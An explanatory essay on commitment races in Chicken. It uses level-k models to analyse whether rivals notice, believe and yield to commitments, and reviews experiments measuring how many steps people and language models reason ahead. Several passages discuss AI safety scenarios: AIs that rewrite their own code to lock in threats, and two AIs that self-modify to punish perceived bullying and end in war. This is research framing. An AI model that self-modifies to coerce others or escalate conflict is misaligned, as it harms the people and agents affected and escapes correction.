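# Do Agents That Reason Only a Few Steps Ahead Recognise Their Rivals' Commitments?

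## Why does a commitment race depend on what rivals notice?

In the game of Chicken, two players drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each must either swerve or go straight. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves and the cars collide. Game theorists use Chicken to model conflicts in which standing firm benefits one side only if the other backs down, such as nuclear crises and disputes over a shared resource.

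It is also the simplest setting for a commitment race, where each agent wants to bind itself before its rivals do, even if that means thinking less first. Some AI safety researchers worry that advanced AI systems, which may be able to bind themselves far more firmly than people can, will enter such races. That depends in part on how well the systems recognise each other's commitments, and an agent that reasons only a few steps ahead may do this badly.

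Call the drivers Alice and Bob, and let their payoffs be these, with Alice's first in each pair:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Alice goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driver has a choice that is best whatever the other does. Alice does better by going straight if Bob swerves (+1 against 0), but by swerving if he goes straight (−1 against −10). A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what she believes the other will do. If Alice thinks Bob will go straight with probability *q*, swerving gives her −*q* on average and going straight gives her (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*. Going straight is better only when *q* is below 1/10, so she should go straight only if she is more than 90% sure that Bob will swerve.

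Suppose Alice now throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it. She has made a commitment, which is a choice that an agent has made harmful or impossible for itself to reverse before its rival acts. Bob now knows that she will go straight, so he will get −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight too. He swerves, and Alice gets +1 because she gave up her own option to swerve. A first-mover advantage is the extra payoff that an agent gets because its rival sees its choice before choosing.

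If the road is dark and Bob cannot see Alice throw out her steering wheel, the act may kill them both, because it doesn't change his calculation. He may have been 95% sure that she would swerve, in which case he goes straight and each of them gets −10. If he has meanwhile reasoned as she did and thrown out his own wheel, the crash is certain. The act can benefit Alice only if Bob knows about it, but it is dangerous whether he knows or not.

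### Reasoning about a rival's reasoning

When neither driver has thrown a steering wheel onto the road, each has to predict what the other will do, while the other does the same. Level-k theory describes how many steps of this reasoning players take. A level-0 player follows a simple rule or picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that others are level-0 and best responds to that belief. In general, a level-k player best responds to the belief that others reason exactly one step less. The ideally rational player in textbooks continues the "he thinks that I think" reasoning without end.

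The closely related cognitive hierarchy model also has players reason in steps, but each player believes the others are a mixture of all the lower levels and best responds to that mixture. A level-2 player, for example, expects to meet some level-0 players and some level-1 players.

Psychologists study this using theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. Its order is the number of minds nested in the inference. "Bob believes that the road is clear" is a first-order thought for Alice, and "Bob believes that I believe that the road is clear" is a second-order one. Order differs from level because Alice might work out Bob's beliefs perfectly and still choose a poor response to them.

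Giving way to a visible commitment seems to require very little reasoning about a rival. Bob has to understand that a car without a steering wheel goes straight, and then choose the option with the higher payoff. Alice has to reason further to make the commitment, because she must foresee that Bob will see that her wheel is gone, conclude that she will go straight, and act on that conclusion.

### The argument for races

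In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that consequentialists are liable to fall into these races. He used the word narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores how a situation came about, so if someone maliciously leaves it with two bad options, it simply takes the less bad one. It will therefore submit to credible threats, and it will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls agents "cowards" for the first disposition and "bullies" for the second.

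Concern for reputation normally stops even a consequentialist from handing over its lunch money if it thinks that doing so invites more bullying later. But when the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, that restraint can fail, and the agent that binds itself first can then largely control what the others do. It wins at Chicken, takes the larger share of a pie, and extracts concessions from anyone it can seriously hurt who hasn't already committed to refuse. Since every such agent can work this out, each has a reason to commit before the others, even though they would do better as a group to learn more about the world and each other first.

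An agent wins a commitment race when its rival learns of or predicts its commitment before settling on a choice. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore defines "first" by what each agent has learned about the other, and treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor. Agents learn about each other along their own subjective timelines, making choices as they go, and a consequentialist's choice at any point gives way to the commitments it has learned about by then. If Alice throws out her steering wheel at noon and Bob, who has not looked, throws out his at five past, Alice gains nothing from acting earlier, because Bob's choice took no account of hers. But if Bob has studied Alice closely and predicts at eleven that she will throw out her wheel at noon, her commitment already comes first for him, although she has yet to make it.

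Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect more trouble from AI than from people, and two of them concern what rivals can observe and trust. An AI can make a drastic commitment just by altering its own code, and it may find it much easier to convince others that the commitment is real. He was thinking especially of agents that bargain by predicting one another without ever meeting. He argued that many observers see such an agent's reasoning itself, so it cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer. These are reasons to expect that rivals will know about a commitment and trust it. They give much less reason to expect that the rivals will then give way, which depends on the rivals being consequentialists in his sense. He introduced the piece as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that it had stood the test of time.

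### Noticing, believing, yielding

The argument thus assumes three things about rivals. A commitment works if the rival notices it (learns that it exists), believes it (takes it to be binding) and yields to it (chooses the best reply). Recognition means noticing and believing the commitment, whether or not the rival then yields. An agent is unresponsive if its choice does not change with what its rival has committed to, whichever step it missed.

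A commitment can fail to influence a rival who notices it too late. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet government switches on a doomsday machine but plans to announce it a few days later, so the machine cannot deter the attack that comes in between. Anthony DiGiovanni describes a version with two AIs in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 plan for its research on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either has seen the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that the AIs could reliably fix this by each demanding 60% only until it verifies an incompatible commitment, because an AI may reason that a rival who sees this escape clause will exploit it by demanding a lot.

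A rival may know of a supposed commitment but take it for a bluff. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents would have noticed the threat, but nothing bound her to carry it out. It was close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a message about one's intentions that takes no sacrifice to send and binds no one. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers an adult threat with the same weakness, a letter that orders British submarine crews to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Retaliation would achieve nothing by then, so an enemy who thinks ahead has reason to doubt that the crews would carry it out. An order that the crews had no power to disobey would remove the doubt, provided that the enemy knew what was in the letter.

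Kokotajlo's main example of disaster shows how agents can fail to yield even when they recognise each other's commitments. Two AIs think briefly about commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One counts demands above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are formal rules for dividing the gains from a bargain, and they can recommend different shares. Many years later the AIs meet, learn about each other and end up in all-out war. Because each had bound itself before they met, neither could give way, even if it understood the other correctly.

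It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone which step went wrong. During a board game, a friend told Kokotajlo that he was committing to make him lose if he played a certain move, and Kokotajlo did not comply. Kokotajlo may have thought the friend would relent, or believed the threat and refused anyway. Likewise, a driver who goes straight at a car with no steering wheel may not have noticed that the wheel was missing, may have suspected a spare, or may have preferred a crash to humiliation. A swerve is also weak evidence that the commitment worked, since a cautious driver would have swerved anyway. Experimenters have to compare behaviour with and without a commitment to show that it had an effect. If it had none, they also need to find out what the rival knew and believed to explain why.

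Small failure rates at each step add up quickly. Let *P* be the probability that Bob notices, believes and yields, and suppose that otherwise he goes straight with probability *q*. Alice's expected payoff from throwing out her wheel is *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − 11*q*) = 1 − 11*q*(1 − *P*). If Bob completes each step nine times in ten, *P* is about 0.73. If he also always goes straight unless a commitment stops him, Alice's expected payoff is about −2, compared with −1 for swerving. Bob would have to complete each step about 94% of the time for committing to match swerving. How much his unreliability hurts Alice depends heavily on what he does by default. If he goes straight only one time in ten when nothing deters him, the same commitment earns her about +0.7.

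But Alice acts on her estimate of *P*, which may be wrong. Expecting rivals to notice, believe and yield is enough to start a race, but the winner profits only if they really do. It is dangerous for agents to be confident that their rivals will yield when those rivals are in fact unresponsive, because the agents then hurry to bind themselves and collide.

Theorists commonly assume that ideally rational agents notice a rival's commitment, believe it and yield to it. A rational player yields by definition, because it best responds to what it believes, so long as it is still free to choose. It believes the commitment if the commitment really binds and it has adequate evidence of that. But rationality doesn't guarantee that it notices. On a dark road, even a perfect reasoner can't see that Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, though it might guess that she had a motive to. Theorists supply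 this step by specifying a game in which Bob moves second and sees what Alice did. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, for example, deals with self-executing commitments that other agents can know about, such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain.

A more recent model, in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), relaxes part of this. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, and calls these simplifications. Agents therefore still believe any commitment they notice, but they do not learn of each other's commitments automatically. Before they bargain, they can open or close the channels that would inform them, so what they notice is partly their choice. Their beliefs about what the other has committed to may also be badly calibrated.

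Humans and trained AI systems can fail at any step. A driver may be watching the road when the rival throws out the steering wheel, may take the gesture for a stunt, or may mind being the one who swerved far more than a payoff of −1 suggests. A language model gets its habits from text and training rewards, and neither necessarily teaches it to treat a rival's binding act as decisive. DiGiovanni reports that his group has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. This evidence is anecdotal, and the subject is much harder than a missing steering wheel, so it tells us little about whether a model would respond to one.

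Training can also produce what looks like yielding in a program that has not recognised any commitment. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) examined simple learning programs in Chicken. With two naive learners, which ignore how their opponent learns, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving. When both programs accounted for the other's learning, the one that assumed larger learning steps by its opponent could make that opponent swerve almost every time while mostly going straight itself. The paper compares a move towards unconditional defiance to throwing out the steering wheel. Yet the losing program need not have formed any belief that its opponent was bound, since its behaviour shifted because swerving had come to bring higher payoffs. This kind of yielding develops through repeated adjustment, which is impossible in a single irreversible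 encounter.

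## What does level-k theory predict about commitments?

Level-k theory makes definite predictions about Chicken once we specify what a level-0 driver does. Theorists usually assume that level 0 picks at random, which here means going straight half the time. The derivation below applies the standard definitions to the payoffs in the table above, and is an illustration, not a published result.

At level 1, Alice believes that Bob is level 0 and equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives her 0 or −1, an average of −0.5, while going straight gives her +1 or −10, an average of −4.5, so she swerves. At level 2, she believes that Bob is level 1 and will swerve, so she goes straight and gets +1 instead of 0. At level 3, she expects Bob to go straight, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of −10. Higher levels continue to alternate, with odd levels swerving and even levels going straight.

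More reasoning therefore doesn't bring a driver closer to a settled answer. Two level-2 drivers are each certain that the other will swerve, and they crash. A level-3 driver who meets a level-1 driver swerves needlessly, since the other was going to swerve too. Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, trace the difficulty to a 1928 passage by the economist Oskar Morgenstern about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes leaves the Dover train at an intermediate station because he expects Moriarty to overtake it on a faster train. A cleverer Moriarty would have gone to the intermediate station, and a cleverer Holmes would then have stayed on the train. Schipper and Zhou also concede that they don't know how the levels relate to how people actually think, and they think "level-k best response" would be a better name than "level-k thinking".

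### Adding a visible commitment

Suppose Alice can lock in "straight" without penalty before the drivers choose, and Bob sees whether she has. If she locks in, only Bob has a choice left. If she doesn't, they play ordinary Chicken.

If Bob sees the lock-in, he does better by swerving, however deeply he thinks Alice reasons, because she has no choice left for him to predict. Responding to the commitment therefore takes one step of reasoning, so Bob swerves at level 1 and every level above it, provided he bases his choice on what he sees. A level-0 Bob picks at random whatever has happened, so he goes straight half the time.

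Alice needs more steps of reasoning to want to commit. At level 1 she believes that Bob will pick at random whether or not she locks in, so locking in would bring her −4.5, while swerving would bring −0.5. At level 2 she believes that Bob is level 1 and will swerve whether or not she locks in, so she can get +1 just by going straight. At level 3 she believes that Bob is level 2 and will go straight unless she locks in. Locking in then gets her +1, which is 2 more than the −1 she would get by swerving, her best option without a commitment. Level 3 is therefore the lowest level at which she has a reason to commit.

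| Level | Choice in ordinary Chicken | Alice's expected gain from locking in | Bob's reply if he takes the lock-in into account | Bob's choice if he ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swerve | −4 | swerve | swerve |
| 2 | straight | 0 | swerve | straight |
| 3 | swerve | +2 | swerve | swerve |

Wanting to commit *first* takes a further step of reasoning. Suppose both drivers can lock in, but a driver who gains nothing from it doesn't. Alice at level 3 wants to lock in but is in no hurry, because the level-2 Bob she imagines doesn't plan to. At level 4 she imagines a level-3 Bob who does. She gets −1 if he locks in first and +1 if she does, so she has a reason to rush. Two level-4 drivers each expect to lock in first, and if both lock in before either has looked, they crash. The level at which drivers start to rush depends on the assumption about ties. If level-2 drivers lock in even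 though they gain nothing from it, level-3 drivers already have a reason to rush.

### A rival who ignores what it sees

Suppose that Bob bases his choice only on his initial belief about Alice, as he would if both drivers moved at once. He swerves at level 1, because he expects Alice to choose at random, and at level 3, because he expects her to go straight. But at level 2 he is sure that Alice is a level-1 driver who will swerve, so he goes straight. Her car cannot turn, so they crash and both get −10.

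Bob's inattention thus causes a crash at level 2, the level where the commitment could have helped Alice. Level-1 and level-3 Bobs swerve whether or not she commits. A level-2 Bob goes straight unless he takes the commitment into account. By the earlier calculation, he must do so more than about 82% of the time for locking in to be better for Alice than swerving.

Standard level-k theory doesn't settle which Bob is the right one. As Lin and Palfrey (2024) point out in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, economists have used it almost only for games in which everyone moves at once. In such games, players can't see each other's moves before choosing. One way to apply the theory to a sequential game is to have each player choose a complete plan in advance. Bob's plan would state what he does if Alice locks in and what he does if she doesn't. But a level-2 Bob is certain that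 Alice is level 1 and won't lock in. What he plans to do if she locks in then has no effect on the payoff he expects, so "swerve if she locks in" and "go straight if she locks in" both count as best responses.

Schipper and Zhou work through another game with the same gap. A level-1 player always ends the game on the first move, so a level-2 opponent expects never to get a turn and is indifferent among all her plans for what to do if she gets one. The gap doesn't arise at level 1 in either game, because a level-1 player believes the other player moves at random and so thinks any move is possible.

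### Level-k models of sequential play

*A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) closes this gap by having players best respond at every decision point, including those they never expected to reach. Its main example is the centipede game. A pot starts at $5, and the player who holds it may either take 80% and end the game or pass it to the other player, which doubles it. In a four-stage game, reasoning backwards from the last stage implies that the first player should take at once, but only about 6% of experimental subjects did so. Players in the model differ in level, and they revise their guesses about other people's levels over repeated rounds. The version published later, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013), applies the same idea to bargaining.

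Within a round, though, these players never revise their beliefs about levels. Ho and Su call this an approximation and give two reasons for it. In the games they studied, beliefs at the end of a round are the same whether or not players revise them during the round. In the centipede game, a second player who learned from an unexpected pass would lower her estimate of the first player's level and pass more often herself, which subjects generally didn't do.

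A player can keep the same belief about a rival's level and still respond to the rival's move. In Ho and Su's model, a level-2 Bob who sees Alice lock in continues to believe that she is level 1, although a level-1 Alice would never have locked in. He swerves anyway, because swerving is the best response to a car that must go straight.

Lin and Palfrey treat such surprises as a logical problem and solve it with a version of the cognitive hierarchy. Each player starts from the true proportions of the lower levels and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every move. Level 0 picks at random at each decision, so every move is possible. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) extends the approach to games where players also have private information.

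Schipper and Zhou keep the simpler assumption that a player attributes a single level to her rival, but let that level change during play. At each point, she assumes the rival has the highest level below her own that fits the moves so far. If none fits, she falls back on her belief about level 0. The idea is that people try to explain a surprising move before they dismiss it as a mistake.

When Alice locks in, a level-2 Bob still thinks she is level 1 in Ho and Su's model, but in the other two he concludes that she is picking at random. He swerves in all three, because her car will go straight whatever he believes about her.

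The disagreement does matter when Alice *doesn't* lock in. A level-4 Bob expects a level-3 Alice, who would have locked in. If he keeps that belief, as in Ho and Su's model, he expects her to swerve now that she has missed her chance, so he goes straight. If he follows Schipper and Zhou's rule, he decides that she must be level 2, the highest level that might not have locked in. A level-2 Alice goes straight, so Bob swerves. The theory of updating therefore affects a rival's response to the lack of a commitment much more than its response to a commitment.

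None of these models predicts that Bob will drive into a car that is locked into going straight. To predict that, one has to add a failure of attention or understanding that is separate from his level. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, gives some support for this separation. Liu treats a level as a type of information instead of a limit on sophistication, and shows that choices in the cognitive hierarchy almost always coincide with those of players who are rational, have common belief in rationality, and hold certain restricted beliefs. On that reading, a level-2 driver may reason well from a wrong belief about whom he faces, and would still recognise that a driver without a steering wheel can't swerve.

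Lin and Palfrey also apply their model to the chain-store game, where deterrence requires deeper reasoning than giving way. A store faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. If a competitor stays out, it gets 3 and the store gets 10. If it enters, the store can share the market, which gives each of them 4, or start a price war, which gives each 0. The store gives up 4 now if it fights, and it can gain overall only if fighting keeps later competitors out.

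Lin and Palfrey assume a population with 10% at level 0, 15% at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 15% at level 3. A level-2 store believes that its competitors are level 0 or level 1, whose decisions don't depend on what it has done before, so it never fights. A level-3 store also expects level-2 competitors, who enter if the store has always shared but stay out once it has fought, so it fights in the early periods. The store is building a reputation rather than making a commitment, since it remains free to share next time. But like Alice in Chicken, it must reach level 3 before it imagines a rival whose behaviour it can change.

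The competitors who stay out do what the store hoped, but they don't recognise its strategy. They conclude from one price war that it is level 0 and picks its responses at random, when it is reasoning one step further than they are.

Two steps of reasoning are enough in a different market game. *A cognitive hierarchy model of behavior in the action commitment game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) studies two firms that each choose how much to produce, either in period 1 or after waiting to see what the other did. If both produce 8 units, each earns 64. If one commits to 12 and the other responds by cutting its output to 6, the first earns 72 and the second earns 36.

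A level-1 firm waits. It believes that its rival acts at random, so committing early could not influence the rival, while waiting lets it respond to whatever the rival has produced. A level-2 firm may commit early because it expects a level-1 rival to wait and then adjust. Without the commitment that rival would have produced 8, so the commitment can change its output. In Chicken the level-1 driver was already giving way completely, so a commitment had nothing to change. The depth of reasoning needed for commitment therefore depends on how many steps a player must take before it imagines a rival who can respond and would not have yielded anyway.

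The level-2 firm also has to allow for a rival that chooses at random. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto show that it commits only if the average number of reasoning steps in the population is at least about 1.58. Even then, it hedges by producing 10 units unless the average exceeds 7. Using data from a laboratory experiment with students, they fitted a version of the model in which players make errors. For the first five rounds, the model predicted that 56.5% of choices would be made in period 1, and the actual share was 56%. It was less accurate on bold commitments. Early choices of 10, 11 or 12 units made up about 29% of all choices, but the model predicted 11%. Players evidently tried to lead more often than their estimated depth of reasoning would suggest, which is some evidence that people can want to commit without working through the steps that would justify it.

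### How much depends on the assumptions?

The prediction that Bob swerves at level 1 is very robust because, once Alice has locked in, it follows from the payoffs whatever anyone believes about level 0. The prediction about the level at which Alice wants to commit is much less robust.

Lin and Palfrey defend random choice at level 0 as simple and applicable to any game, but they list alternatives that other researchers have used, such as a level 0 that avoids the action with the worst possible payoff. In Chicken, a level-0 driver of this kind always swerves. Level 1 then goes straight, level 2 swerves, and the pattern shifts down by one level, so Alice gains 2 from locking in at level 2. The same shift occurs with a random level 0 if a crash costs less than 2, because level 1 then prefers to risk going straight. Schipper and Zhou find that a small change in one payoff can also reverse the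 predicted outcome in their own model. This is a problem for experimenters, who control how much money subjects receive but not how much they care about it.

A level-0 player who reacts to commitments would change the predictions more. Suppose a level-0 Bob picks at random in ordinary Chicken but swerves by reflex when he sees a car with no steering wheel. Alice at level 1 expects +1 from locking in and −0.5 otherwise, so she commits after a single step of reasoning. In *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, level-0 players adjust to how earlier games went, so a driver of that kind might also learn to avoid locked-in cars without reasoning about who is in them.

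The cognitive hierarchy, by contrast, predicts that every level above 0 swerves in ordinary Chicken when players reason 1.5 steps on average. The usual version gives the levels a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is that average. At 1.5, a level-2 Alice believes Bob is level 0 with probability 2/5 and level 1 with probability 3/5, so she thinks he will go straight with probability 1/5. Going straight is worthwhile for her only if that probability is below 1/10, so she swerves. She would go straight only if the average were above 4. The probability is about 14% at level 3 and never falls below 11% at higher levels, so those players swerve too. Two level-2 drivers therefore no longer crash, and a Bob who ignores Alice's lock-in is much less dangerous to her, because at any level above 0 he was going to swerve anyway.

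Alice therefore has less to gain from committing. If Bob keeps his initial beliefs when he sees that she hasn't locked in, she never commits at any level, because the only rivals who might go straight are random ones whom she cannot influence. If he updates his beliefs as in Lin and Palfrey's model, he becomes more confident that she isn't random and will swerve, because a random Alice would have locked in half the time. A level-3 Bob's estimate of the probability that she goes straight falls from 14% to 8%, and he goes straight himself.

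This gives Alice someone to deter, but she has to weigh that against the chance of meeting a random Bob. At level 4, locking in brings her about −0.31 and swerving about −0.25. Locking in does better only at level 5, where it brings about −0.25 and swerving about −0.29. If players reason 1.5 steps on average, fewer than 2% of them reason that far.

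## How many steps ahead do people and language models reason?

To measure how many steps a player reasons (her level), researchers need a game in which each level leads to a different choice. Chicken doesn't work, because players at every odd level swerve and players at every even level go straight. Most studies instead use games in which players choose from many numbers, and infer a player's level from the number she picks.

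In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to guess at random, averaging 50, and picks two-thirds of that, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. The numbers shrink towards 0 as the levels rise. Everyone picking 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose four players guess 50, 33, 33 and 22. The average is 34.5 and two-thirds of that is 23, so the level-2 player wins. If a fifth player had reasoned to 0, the target would have dropped to about 18, and 22 would still have won.

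In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game with simpler arithmetic. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player will naturally ask for 20, which counts as level 0. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. If Alice asks for 18 and Bob for 19, she gets 38 and he gets 19. If she had reasoned one step further and asked for 17, she would have got only 17.

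### Experiments with people

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13 a round. In the two-thirds version, 67 people played and their first guesses averaged 36.7. Nearly half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, no more than a tenth were at step 3 or beyond, and nobody guessed 0. Many of the other guesses fell between the predicted numbers or above 50, so the levels describe the data only roughly.

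Over four rounds the guesses moved towards 0, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two when Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average. That average gave people a new starting point each round, so their guesses could move towards 0 without deeper reasoning.

In 2006 Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published a two-player version in which each player has a separate range and multiplier. For example, one player picks from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the other's number, while the other picks from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the first's. At level 1 the first player expects 300, the middle of the other's range, and picks 150. The second expects 500 and aims for 750, but picks 500 because that is the upper limit. At level 2 they pick 250 and 225. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, reanalysed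 the choices of 88 people who played 16 such games. They estimated an average of 1.78 steps of reasoning, with a wide margin of error (0.81 to 3.00).

Arad and Rubinstein gave their game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They also gave two variants to other students from the same courses:

| Request | Level | Basic game | Bonus also for 20 against 11 | Going lower costs nothing extra |
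|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9 | 20% | 7% | 16% |

Almost everyone who asked for 17, 18 or 19 in the basic game explained their choice with this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Players who asked for lower amounts often said they were guessing. Only one student described four steps. In the statistical model that best fits the basic game, 5% of players are at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3, but the model treats about a third of choices as random errors.

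### Why do people stop after two or three steps?

A player's measured level depends on both how far she can reason and how far she thinks the others will, so it may understate her ability. Someone who could easily work through ten steps should still guess 33 if she expects everyone else to guess at random. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the best first guess, given what the others did, was about 25. That counts as step 2, so the people who stopped there played nearly as well as possible.

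The variants of the 11–20 game give stronger evidence that expectations matter. In the first variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 slightly more attractive without making the reasoning harder. Arad and Rubinstein assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have been about equally able. The share of level-1 choices rose from 12% to 47%, and that of level-3 choices fell from 32% to 10%. This shift probably happened because students expected more people to ask for 20 and therefore asked for 19. Most of them overestimated how many would. Against the students' actual choices, asking for 18 would have earned about 27 shekels on average, and asking for 19 about 22.

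The second variant tested whether people stop at 17 because each further step costs them another shekel. Every number below 20 now paid 17 before any bonus, yet players still rarely went beyond level 3. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps.

This is less certain than the effect of expectations on the lower levels, since nobody in these experiments had good reason to expect a level-3 opponent. Even with such a reason, people might struggle to go further. Arad and Rubinstein cite psychologists who found that most people can't follow a sentence in which A and B think about each other's thoughts four layers deep. But a player doesn't have to hold such a sentence in mind, because she can count down from 20 and remember only the last answer.

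Asking players what they expect separates ability from expectations more directly. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, did this with 394 students who played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The students chose one of ten strategies for a whole game, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy. A student who always defects might believe that the others choose at random, which makes her level 1, or that they always defect too, which makes her level 2.

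In the first game, 15% of students had choices and beliefs that fitted only level 1, 20% fitted only level 2, and 35% fitted both. By the last game, these shares were 8%, 33% and 26%. In both games, about a third fitted neither. These shares depend on how much error is allowed, and Gill and Rosokha chose the amount that let them assign the most students to a single level. They did not look for levels above 2. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1, so a student's level seems to depend on ability as well as expectations.

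### Language models in the same games

Kader and Lee compared three standard language models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They asked each model for 100 independent responses to each game. The table gives the average number of steps, estimated using the cognitive hierarchy model, along with estimates for people from earlier experiments. In the second column, players aim for four-thirds of the average instead of two-thirds, so each step raises their choice towards 100.

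| | Guess 2/3 of the average | Guess 4/3 of the average | Two-player guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
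| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models generally did better than the standard ones, but no model reasoned a consistent number of steps ahead. Claude Sonnet 4 went from four steps to none when the multiplier changed, and o1-preview reasoned much further ahead than people in the guessing games but less far in the 11–20 game. Kader and Lee suspect that the guessing games in the models' training data were mostly versions in which the numbers go down. They may be right, but the estimate for people is also very low when the numbers go up, so training data need not be the whole explanation.

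The estimates are also fragile. The first column gives 0.00 for people in Nagel's data, although nearly half of her players guessed close to what a level 1 or level 2 player would. For the 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the same students' choices and got 2.36 steps instead of 3.14. We therefore can't conclude much from a difference of half a step between a model and people.

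*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, of 22 models in 13 games. The games ranged from pure conflict to cooperation, and in some, one player moved first while the other watched. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most games, though smaller models sometimes matched them. Asking a model to think step by step helped some weaker reasoners but could distract stronger ones. Jia and colleagues estimated depth of reasoning together with sensitivity to payoffs, and assumed a player at a higher level also makes fewer errors. A model that plays consistently may therefore appear to reason deeply.

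Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined whether models reason through a game or just recall a typical answer. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 360 combinations of model size and other settings. In the two-thirds guessing game, each model's guesses were mostly one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread across several levels of reasoning. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time.

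On the usual count, 44.4 is less than one step from 50. But it is also 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice, so the model may have taken two steps from 100. Nagel found that 100 fitted badly as a starting point for people, but a language model may not start where people do. The way a model is stored can also affect its guess. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9, close to the equilibrium, when Teo stored each parameter in four bits, and about 44.5, close to level 0, when he used eight.

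Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute, and people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The largest model usually kept contributing even when Teo told it that this was the last round, so contributing could no longer encourage future cooperation.

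Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning that goes with the type of game and then stick to it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end. The models' behaviour fits this conclusion, but Teo did not examine their internal workings. The Qwen 2.5 models are also small and fairly old, and Teo notes that larger models in another study did defect in the last round.

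### Games that models haven't memorised

Economists have published results from the guessing game for decades, so a model could give a level-2 answer because its training data includes reports of people doing so. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes earlier work in which models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with random payoff tables. In other work, models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs had made it wrong.

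Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level has its own correct choice up to at least level 9, and the published answers no longer apply. In one, five players sit in a ring and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. Asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour earns a bonus of 10, and asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour earns a bonus of 3. The correct requests for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that only follows the pattern "subtract 3" will go wrong at level 4, where the correct request rises to 18.

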